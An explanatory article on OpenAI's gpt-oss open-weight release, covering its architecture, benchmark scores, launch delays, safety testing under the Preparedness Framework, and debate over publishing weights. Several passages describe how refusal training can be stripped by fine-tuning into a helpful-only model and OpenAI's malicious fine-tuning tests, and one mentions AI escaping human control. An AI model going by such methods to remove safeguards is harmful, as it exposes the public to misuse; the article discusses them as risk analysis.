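# OpenAI's return to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025

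## What gpt-oss is and what an open-weight release means

gpt-oss is a pair of language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. Both are reasoning models: before they answer, they write a chain of thought, a stretch of working text in which they go through the problem. People who use ChatGPT send their questions to OpenAI's computers and get answers back. With gpt-oss, anyone could download the models themselves from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and run them on their own machines under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) the company described them as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, anyone may download.

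OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It announced the model in February but at first published only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It then released larger versions, ending with the complete model, which has 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as a service on its own computers, and for five years it kept the weights of its new language models private. It did openly release other kinds of models in those years, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

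### Weights, refusals and recall

A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights. To run the model, a program converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities are good. The program is comparatively short. Nearly everything that cost money to learn is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

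"Open source" is a more demanding label than "open-weight", though many people use the two interchangeably. Open-source software comes with its source code, and the nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code. *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, counts any model with downloadable weights as open source. The company's Openness Index is stricter. It awards up to 6 points for availability, meaning the weights and licence, and up to 12 for disclosure about data, methods and training code (Artificial Analysis, *All indexes*). gpt-oss does well on availability and much less well on disclosure. OpenAI published the weights and a fair description of the architecture but disclosed little about the data beyond a general description, and Fortune (2025) reported experts'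 view that the models were hardly "open".

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change its behavior or performance. It needs far less data and computing than the original training because the model has already learned grammar, facts and most of its skills. A company might fine-tune gpt-oss on its own documents. Developers use the same kind of process to make models refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the method as deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI used it to make gpt-oss refuse requests such as those for illicit advice and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal.

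A model learns to refuse through training, and that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else. Someone who has the weights can therefore weaken it by training the model on examples in which it complies. The result is close to a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request. As a second precaution, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the text on which it first trained the models. This is harder to undo because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, but they may well be able to do so by fine-tuning the model on scientific papers or giving it a search tool.

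A company that hosts its model can monitor requests for suspicious use, close accounts, add filters or withdraw the model, because every request passes through its servers. None of these measures work on downloaded copies. If OpenAI deleted gpt-oss from Hugging Face, existing copies would still run, and nobody would have to install a safer version if it published one. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it could not add protections or revoke access after release.

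Customers may value open weights because a hospital or bank, for example, can run the model on its own premises without sending confidential records to an outside company, and no supplier can switch the model off. The drawback is that any safety judgement has to come before release and cover both the model as OpenAI shipped it and what people could plausibly turn it into. Some responsibility also shifts to those who build with the model. OpenAI called its document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card", saying that other people would build the systems around gpt-oss, and it warned that some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match those around its hosted products.

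### How the two models work

Both models take in and produce only text. They are transformers, the standard design for language models, in a variant called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through nearly all of the weights. In gpt-oss, each layer contains a collection of small networks, called experts, and each token passes through four of them.

The selection works like this. A component called the router takes the token's current representation, a string of 2,880 numbers, and computes from it one score for each expert in the layer. It keeps the four highest scores and drops the others. A function called a softmax converts the four scores into shares that add up to one, and the layer combines the outputs of the four experts in those proportions. The next layer then repeats the procedure with its own router and its own experts. (The word "expert" can mislead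 here. Nobody assigns one network to chemistry and another to French; whatever division of labour there is emerges in training.)

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts in use per token | 4 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Size of the file | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

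The active parameters, or weights, are fewer than the total because each token is routed to only some of the experts. In the larger model, the experts hold 114.71 billion parameters, and each token uses four of the 128 experts in each layer, or about 3.6 billion parameters in all. The attention parameters, which let the model relate each token to earlier ones, add 0.96 billion, and the table that turns the final result back into tokens adds 0.58 billion, which brings the active total to 5.1 billion. gpt-oss-120b has more layers and more experts per layer than the smaller model, but dividing the expert parameters by the total number of experts across all layers gives about 25 million per expert in both models.

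Routing saves computation. It does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and the machine has to keep all of them at hand. At the customary 16 bits per parameter, 116.83 billion parameters would take up about 234 GB, which would fill three 80 GB GPUs (the processors on which most AI models run) almost to the brim. OpenAI got around this by storing the expert parameters in a compressed format, MXFP4, that needs 4.25 bits for each. The model card does not give the precision of the remaining parameters, but if they take 16 bits the sum is easy to do:

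- experts: 114.71 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 60.9 GB
- everything else: 2.12 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 4.2 GB
- together: 65.2 GB, or 60.7 GiB (a GiB is about 1.074 GB)

OpenAI reports 60.8 GiB. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 12.8 GiB, which matches the published figure, so the assumption about the 16 bits is probably right.

A single 80 GB GPU therefore holds the larger model with about 15 GB to spare. The model needs some of that space to store intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Half of its layers use only the last 128 tokens, so they store very little. For the other 18 layers, the dimensions in the model card imply a total of roughly 37 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or less than 5 GB for the longest text the model accepts, 131,072 tokens. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 GB of memory, including many good laptops.

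Training the models took much more hardware than running them does. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, which is about twelve and a half weeks on a thousand of them. The smaller model took a little over a tenth as much. OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The techniques were similar to those used for o3, one of OpenAI's leading hosted models at the time. In this phase the models also learned to search the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer supplies.

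Users can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high with a short line in the instructions. The setting affects some tasks much more than others. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at the low setting and 92.5% at the high one. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, its score rose only from 85.9% to 90.0%. This is roughly what one would expect, because longer reasoning can help a model work out a proof but can't give it a fact it never learned. The gap between the two gpt-oss models also depends on the task. At the high setting, the smaller model scored within a point of the larger one on AIME 2025 but almost nine points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on knowledge.

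### Scores at launch

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three of its own hosted reasoning models: o3-mini, the newer o4-mini, and o3, the strongest of the three. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, matched or exceeded o4-mini in competitive programming, general problem solving and tool use, and outperformed it in mathematics and on health questions. It made a weaker claim in the model card, where it wrote that gpt-oss-120b "approaches" o4-mini.

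Results on MMMLU, a version of MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages, support the more cautious wording. With every model at its high setting, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for o3-mini, 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3. gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had advertised as similar to o3-mini on common benchmarks, scored 75.7%, five points below o3-mini. The shortfall was widest in languages with little text online. In Yoruba, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and o3 scored 78.0%, an unsurprising gap given that gpt-oss-120b was trained mostly on English text.

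These are all OpenAI's own measurements. Artificial Analysis ran independent tests the same week, and Willison (2025) quoted its finding that gpt-oss-120b beat o3-mini but came in behind o4-mini and o3. It was the most capable American open-weight model, but two considerably larger Chinese models scored higher on the company's combined index, DeepSeek R1 with 59 and Qwen3 235B with 64. The main advantage of gpt-oss-120b was efficiency. It was the strongest model that fitted on one H100, and Artificial Analysis (2025) found that it completed the full set of tests with a quarter of the tokens that o4-mini used. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it low among open-weight models of similar size, a class then led by Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-VL.

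### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI decides whether a model is too dangerous to release under a policy of its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025 and applied to gpt-oss, is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The company follows three kinds of capability closely enough to call them Tracked Categories, and for each it describes a level called High, at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm:

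- **Biological and chemical.** The model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
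- **AI self-improvement.** The model is worth as much to OpenAI as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

Above High stands Critical, for capabilities that open up a new kind of threat without precedent. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it; one at the Critical level must have them even while it is still under development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. (OpenAI has since placed a model at the upper level: in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The policy itself is also changing, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that August.)

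The High capability threshold matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The framework lists three ways to argue that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a capable model: the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks, the company monitors use and intervenes, or only trustworthy people get access. Publishing the weights weakens the first argument and rules out the other two. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended almost entirely on showing that the model's capabilities fell below High.

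Under the framework, releasing a model's weights can require a fresh assessment, and the tests should include fine-tuning when outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. OpenAI reported that the standard gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High thresholds in all three categories, and that it remained below High in biology and cybersecurity even after the company fine-tuned it as an attacker might.

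A finding of "below High" concerns only harms on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. Much ordinary crime, such as fraud, harassment or a break-in at a single company, falls far below that threshold. OpenAI addresses these smaller harms through other measures, including refusal training, usage rules and monitoring of its own services. That monitoring does not cover copies of gpt-oss running on other people's machines, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

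## From the "wrong side of history" remark to the release, through two delays

On 31 January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions from the public on Reddit. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. An AFP report in Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), described the attention R1 was getting for its performance and supposed low cost. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*, a user called lolzinventor asked whether OpenAI would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research".

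Altman replied that the company was discussing it. He wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and said that OpenAI needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that it was "not our current highest priority" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

AFP and eWeek both printed these qualifications, but people who quoted the remark later tended to drop them. When gpt-oss came out in August, for example, Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, wrote that Altman had admitted the company was on the wrong side of history about opening up its models, and did not mention the qualifications. In full, the remark was a chief executive's personal opinion, which some of his colleagues did not share, about a question OpenAI had not settled and did not treat as urgent. Without the qualifications, it sounds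 like a company announcing a change of policy. Altman also didn't say which weights OpenAI might release, and publishing an old model would have satisfied lolzinventor's request as worded.

Another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed OpenAI's plans for future models. Altman called R1 "a very good model" and said OpenAI would keep producing better models, but with a smaller lead than in previous years.

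### The announcement in March

Two months later, on Monday 31 March, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model with reasoning in the coming months. He wrote that the company had been thinking about it for a long time but other priorities had taken precedence, and "now it feels important to do" (quoted in TMTPost, *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's First Open-Weight AI Model in Years*, 2025).

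Altman said that OpenAI still had some decisions to make about the model and would hold events for developers, first in San Francisco within a few weeks and then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*). Developers could apply from the same day, and the company planned to show them early prototypes (Crouse, 2025, *Developers Wanted*). OpenAI also posted a form, *Open model feedback*, asking outsiders how to make the model as useful as possible. Many people made fun of the form, but Lambert, in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, saw it as a sign that OpenAI was trying to learn which uses need open weights because a hosted model cannot serve them.

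Altman also promised, in the post quoted by Tom's Guide in *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*, that OpenAI would evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework like any other. He said it would do extra work because it knew that people would modify the model after release. So OpenAI had publicly committed to testing for modification more than three months before it postponed the launch for "additional" safety tests.

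Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users, a clause aimed at companies like OpenAI. Altman also promised that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" of that sort, and the Apache 2.0 licence it eventually chose has no such limit.

### June: "something unexpected and quite amazing"

OpenAI had aimed to release the model in June. On 10 June, Altman wrote on X that people should expect it "later this summer but not June". (Tech Edition gives that date in *OpenAI delays the release of new open model until later this summer*; some outlets give 11 June, probably because of time zones.) He said the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" that would be worth the wait but needed a bit longer. He did not mention safety. A month later, BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* pointed out that he had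 never explained what the researchers had done.

Journalists interpreted Altman's post differently. Tech Edition reported an "unexpected and quite amazing breakthrough", though the word "breakthrough" does not appear in the post as other outlets reproduced it. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* suggested that competition from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, which all had open-weight models by then, might have forced the delay, with the amazing discovery as a cover story. That was conjecture, and competitive pressure is also compatible with what Altman said, since a team that has found an improvement has more reason to wait for it when its rivals are improving too.

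### July: weights that "can't be pulled back"

On 10 July, The Decoder, in *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), cited a report from The Verge that OpenAI's open-weight model would appear the following week, with abilities similar to o3-mini's. The next day, Altman confirmed that OpenAI had planned to launch it then, but called off the launch. He wrote that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and that he was not sure how long this would take. He said he trusted people to build great things with the model, but "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

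Aidan Clark, whom The Decoder described as OpenAI's head of research, made the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can deprecate, or retire, any model it hosts. Clark also called the model phenomenal and said the standard for an open release was high. That standard could cover quality as well as safety, so his explanation was a little broader than Altman's.

Neither man named the high-risk areas or mentioned a failed test. Published weights can't be recalled, which is a good reason to be surer about an open model than about a hosted one. But that would have been equally true on the original release date, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI found only days before the launch that it needed more tests. Altman did say that releasing such a model was "new for us", so the company may have underestimated how long the checks would take, though he didn't say that it had.

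The first postponement moved the launch from June to mid-July, a delay of at least two weeks, and the second moved it from the week of 14 July to 5 August, about three weeks. OpenAI gave safety as its reason only for the second.

Other explanations for the July delay appeared within hours, most of them about China. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the same day Altman announced the postponement. In martinald's thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (2025), one commenter wondered whether the timing was a coincidence and argued that OpenAI could not risk releasing a middling model. Another asked whether "safety tests" for language models were just marketing. Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, in the South China Morning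 Post, presented the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models, but noted that its closed models were still months ahead.

Between 21 and 31 July, Alibaba's Qwen team and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released a series of open-weight models, from 30 billion to 480 billion parameters. Willison (2025) listed them on 30 July and observed that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese laboratories. He wondered whether OpenAI was holding its model back partly because it wanted the model to be notably better than these.

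All of this is conjecture from dates that coincide. If OpenAI did wait to overtake the Chinese models, it largely failed, since Artificial Analysis placed gpt-oss-120b below DeepSeek R1 and the much larger Qwen3 235B at launch. OpenAI also declined to publish comparisons with Chinese models on release day. Goldman reported that the company told journalists it was confident in its comparisons with its own models and would leave the rest to others. If OpenAI had spent three weeks trying to beat Qwen and succeeded, it would presumably have said so, but its silence doesn't show whether it tried and failed or never tried.

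### How OpenAI used the extra time

OpenAI did do safety work on gpt-oss. In the week of the release, it published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes its attempt to fine-tune gpt-oss as an attacker might, which it called malicious fine-tuning. The paper includes no timeline of the work, but a few details allow rough dating.

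The earliest date is in the bibliography, which lists 16 May 2025 as the day the researchers accessed the source for two collections of hacking puzzles, the sort used in security competitions. This is eight weeks before the July delay and more than three weeks before the June one. An access date alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already used puzzles of this kind to test o3, and somebody may have copied the reference from another document. But the date fits Altman's promise in March and makes it likely that preparations were under way before either delay.

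A second clue comes from tests that SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran with OpenAI on gpt-oss before and after the fine-tuning meant to bring out its biological abilities. Wallace and colleagues say they left Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking out of these tests because both models came out after the SecureBio analysis was complete. Kimi K2 came out on 11 July. If their explanation is literally true, OpenAI already had a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, and outside test results for it, by the day Altman announced that the company needed more time.

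Testing seems to have continued afterwards. OpenAI did include the same two models in its own biology tests, and Willison lists the thinking version of Qwen3 235B as released on 25 July. The name fits that version, and if OpenAI used it, the company was still running comparisons in the last eleven days before gpt-oss came out. The researchers were also still consulting sources on 1 August, the access date they give for another set of security challenges.

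The outside review is harder to date. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and other outsiders to comment on its method, on condition that any recommendation be feasible within 14 business days. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) does not date the exchange, and the reviewers could have been working towards either the launch originally planned for the week of 14 July or the actual release. Counting back 14 business days from the planned launch gives a start in late June. Counting forward from Monday 14 July gives an end on Thursday 31 July, just before the release.

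METR's account of the order of events slightly favours June or early July for the review. The reviewers at first saw only results for the hosted o4-mini, and OpenAI then took their advice into account when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b. If SecureBio tested the model those experiments produced, the advice must have come before 11 July. But OpenAI may have fine-tuned gpt-oss more than once, in which case SecureBio could have tested an early version and the review could have come later.

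OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, may also have had a bearing on the "high-risk areas". In a safety report published on 17 July, six days after the postponement, OpenAI treated Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues mention this as a reason why it was especially important to test gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI would have known of the assessment before it published the report, and it would have been odd to put strict safeguards around one model after releasing another, days earlier, without looking again at the same risk. This link is an inference from the dates, and Altman never connected the postponement to Agent.

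These details support a modest version of OpenAI's explanation. Safety testing continued during the delay, though much of the work was done earlier, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded before the release that the fine-tuned model remained below High. The documents don't show whether testing filled the whole 25 days or whether OpenAI was also improving the model in other ways. The published experiments used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, so the model changed somewhat between those tests and the release. The researchers said its final capabilities were similar, but the extent of the change is otherwise unclear.

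### Why OpenAI released the models

OpenAI released gpt-oss on Tuesday 5 August and GPT-5, its new hosted model, two days later. By then, the company's executives had given several reasons for returning to open weights, and outsiders had suggested less flattering ones.

The most practical reason was customer demand. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 April, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that conversations with start-ups and developers had made the need clear. Some wanted to fine-tune a model for a specialised task or control how quickly it responded, while others wanted to run it on their own premises with full control of their data. On release day, OpenAI made a similar case for governments in *Open weights and AI for all*, saying that they could run an open-weight model locally where data may not leave the country and an outside cloud service is not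 an option.

Industry observers found this plausible and added a commercial argument. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*, interviewed Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, who gave the example of a manufacturer that wants AI in machinery with no internet connection, where OpenAI could not sell it a hosted model. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said OpenAI could also lose larger contracts. If part of a system it is building for a company has to run in the company's own data centre or on a robot, OpenAI has to leave that part to another developer's model unless it has an open one. Google had already solved the problem by offering its small open Gemma models alongside the closed Gemini family.

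Outsiders cannot check Lightcap's account of private conversations, so the best evidence for this motive is the product. OpenAI chose a licence with few conditions and made both models small enough to run on customers' own hardware. These choices make sense if OpenAI wanted to reach customers who want to run a model themselves, but also if it mainly wanted to win developers away from Chinese models.

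At the briefing before the release, OpenAI described gpt-oss as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted, but Goldman called it clearly a strategic response to growing open-source competition. Altman soon said much the same. At a media briefing that August, he said that if OpenAI had not acted, the world would have come to be "mostly built on Chinese open source models", and that this "loomed large" in the decision, though it was not the only factor. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next-gen AI advances*, which drew on CNBC's report of his remarks, named DeepSeek and Kimi K2 as models that had influenced the decision. DeepSeek may well have done so, but Kimi K2 came out when OpenAI's open model was already due for launch within days, so it can have affected the timing at most.

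The extent of DeepSeek's influence is less certain. Altman went from "not our current highest priority" at the end of January to "now it feels important" at the end of March, the two months in which R1 dominated discussion of AI, which suggests that it may have had some influence. But Rao did not regard the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek, because he thought people in the field already knew that Chinese companies had caught up. Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, put more weight on the flood of Chinese open models that followed R1, and thought that gpt-oss's release might prove more consequential than GPT-5's.

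Several observers thought that the deeper cause was OpenAI's shrinking lead. The company was hardly in trouble. Around the time of the March announcement it raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. But customers accept a closed model more readily when no rival comes close. Rao argued that value was moving from the models themselves to the systems that businesses build around them. On this view, OpenAI stood to lose influence, goodwill and the community's ideas if developers built on other companies' models, above all Meta's, then the leading open family in the West. Altman's Reddit comment about keeping less of a lead is evidence that he saw the gap closing, but not that this was why he wanted to release weights, since he was answering a different question.

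The idea of an open release was much older than DeepSeek's success. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he would like to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, before Stability AI (the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion) or someone else did. He reasoned that it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, quoted in Willison (2026), became public through the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.

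OpenAI did not carry out that plan, and a private email from 2022 about a different model, when there were few competitors, can't establish why the company acted in 2025. By then there were so many open models that one more could hardly have discouraged the rest. Still, the email confirms Altman's claim in March that OpenAI had long been thinking about releasing open weights. It also gives some reason to take the competitive explanations seriously, including those the company was reluctant to offer at its press briefing.

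OpenAI's public case was more political. On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needed a balance of open and closed models for "U.S.-led democratic AI" to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. He argued that open models would spread democratic principles and give developers tools, while closed models would protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse. In August, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack created in the United States. The company's policy statement called this building on "American rails".

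The argument was in tension with OpenAI's earlier statements. In a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, OpenAI had acknowledged that open weights help research and let people run models locally, but defended hosting its best models because it could keep finding and reducing risks after release. It had also cited the danger that Chinese companies would use its technology to improve their own models. Rao thought the company was "talking out of both sides" because it still called open release dangerous but wanted the community that open models attract. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI could consistently hold that some models are safe to release and others are not, and Greg Brockman, its president, described gpt-oss as complementary to the hosted products. But OpenAI would have to be able to tell which models are safe to release.

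It also helped that OpenAI had little to lose from the release. Rao had predicted in April that the company would choose a model that was big, but not so big that it competed with its own paid products. Shortly before the launch, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the design. He thought this was a deliberate way to release something useful without giving away the techniques behind its best models. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that Meta and the French company Mistral had also left proprietary information out of their open models. With GPT-5 arriving on the Thursday, customers who wanted OpenAI's strongest model still had to get it from OpenAI.

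## The main views of the release

Most people who judged gpt-oss took one of four positions, though several held parts of more than one. OpenAI considered the release safe enough to be worth the benefits. Some safety researchers wanted stricter conditions because releasing a model's weights can't be undone. Advocates of open source thought the company had waited too long and published too little. Others, in line with White House policy, cared most about whether the world would build on American or Chinese models.

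### OpenAI's two conditions

Developers who published weights had usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out the flaw in this: refusal rates describe the released model, and a determined attacker will use an altered one. In its malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI therefore played the part of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. (An attacker who had those means would gain little from gpt-oss.)

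OpenAI's argument then requires that the altered model stay below High capability and add little to what attackers can already get. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do so little once the weights are out. They did not explain the connection, but presumably they reasoned that someone who can't download gpt-oss will download DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 instead. Withholding gpt-oss would then prevent only the harm that people couldn't do with those other models.

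Neither condition would be enough alone. A model could stay below High and still be far better than any other open model, so publishing it would give attackers new capabilities. If developers compared their models only with those of competitors, each could justify going slightly further than the last. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases might push the frontier to High or even Critical without any single release making a clear jump.

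Altman believed that "far more good than bad" would come of the release, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He thought people should be able to control and modify their own AI when they need to, and to keep their data private. OpenAI said that open models also help small organizations and emerging markets that lack the money or flexibility to adopt proprietary ones. It expected safety research to benefit too. The company had not trained the models' chains of thought directly, so outsiders could study whether reading them exposes misbehavior, and it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems.

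These arguments apply to this release rather than to open weights in general. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach the High capability threshold if progress continued, and that releasing them safely would then require new techniques, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model for particular tasks. By OpenAI's reasoning, it might have to withhold the weights of a future gpt-oss model.

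Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticized the release but thought OpenAI had chosen the right rule for anyone determined to publish weights, "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". OpenAI's announcement said the findings had informed its decision, but did not say that different findings would have prevented the release. The High threshold has a basis in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would "significantly advance" what other open models could do in biology, and it gave no figure for "significantly".

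### The case for a wider margin

A developer can't take back published weights, so it can't correct the mistake if it underestimates their danger, and attackers can use every later improvement in fine-tuning. A test result just below the danger threshold might therefore be acceptable for a hosted model but not for published weights.

Views of the release depend much on who bears the burden of proof. Two months earlier, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, discussed an admission by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. When tests are uncertain, failing to show that a model is dangerous can be very different from ruling out that it is.

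Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied the more demanding standard to gpt-oss when it came out, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He was fairly happy with OpenAI's evaluations but did not accept that they ruled out High capability in biology. He put the chance that the model would turn out to have met the threshold at about 25%. On that estimate OpenAI's conclusion was probably right, but the risk of error was high for a decision that can't be reversed.

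In his June essay, he roughly estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year, on average across the possible outcomes. He reasoned that Covid had killed about 30 million people and that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much worse than Covid. He called the estimate quite uncertain. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

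Greenblatt tentatively supported the release, though the deaths he expected from it made him reluctant to endorse it. He estimated about 2,000, taking into account that other developers were releasing models anyway. He worried more about AI systems escaping human control, which he thought roughly 30% likely, and he expected open weights to reduce that danger by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

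Greenblatt objects to the way such decisions are made. He wrote that it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model with a reasonable chance of crossing the bioweapons threshold unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed, representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. The people who might die in a pandemic have not agreed to the trade-off, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome. He also wanted experts without such an interest to scrutinise developers' evaluations and be free to comment in public.

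METR reviewed OpenAI's method but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights. It asked OpenAI to publish its thresholds. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed before testing. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Ideally, in METR's view, a developer would publish its thresholds and not update them for each new model. As a compromise, a developer could update them regularly if it showed the new ones to the public or outside reviewers before any test that used them. Otherwise, nobody outside the company can check that it didn't change the thresholds after seeing the results.

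OpenAI's defence is that it weighs test results together with threat models and available safeguards. This defence has some merit, since a model can do well on a benchmark and still lack the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. But it matters more who makes a decision when the decision depends more on judgement. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve its account before publication. METR said that its conclusions did not change during this process, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at the company's request.

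Some people who share these worries still thought OpenAI had done well. Mowshowitz quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the company for fine-tuning the model, seeking outside feedback and reporting which recommendations it had rejected. Adler also said that OpenAI had once promised to test all its frontier models this rigorously, but had broken the promise and then quietly withdrawn it. If he is right, a developer's own rules offer little protection. David Manheim, a risk researcher who dislikes the open release of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, but called that "a very low bar".

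Commenters on Greenblatt's post disagreed about the danger itself. One with laboratory experience wrote that making a weapon takes manual skills, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample, that existing tests barely measure. He concluded that nobody really knows how much biological risk these models pose. Another thought the risk was close to zero because gpt-oss made so many things up.

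### Overdue, and not open enough

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit devoted to open-source development. According to *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the theory was that AI would advance more safely and do more good if the wider community could inspect, use and improve it. People who still believe this think OpenAI needed to justify its years of closed models rather than the release. The blog post *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss*, on Interconnected, welcomed the release but called it "a rather low bar", and credited DeepSeek with paving the way. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, traced the release to a summit in Paris six months earlier, where, according to Turing Post, Altman said that OpenAI was serious about open source.

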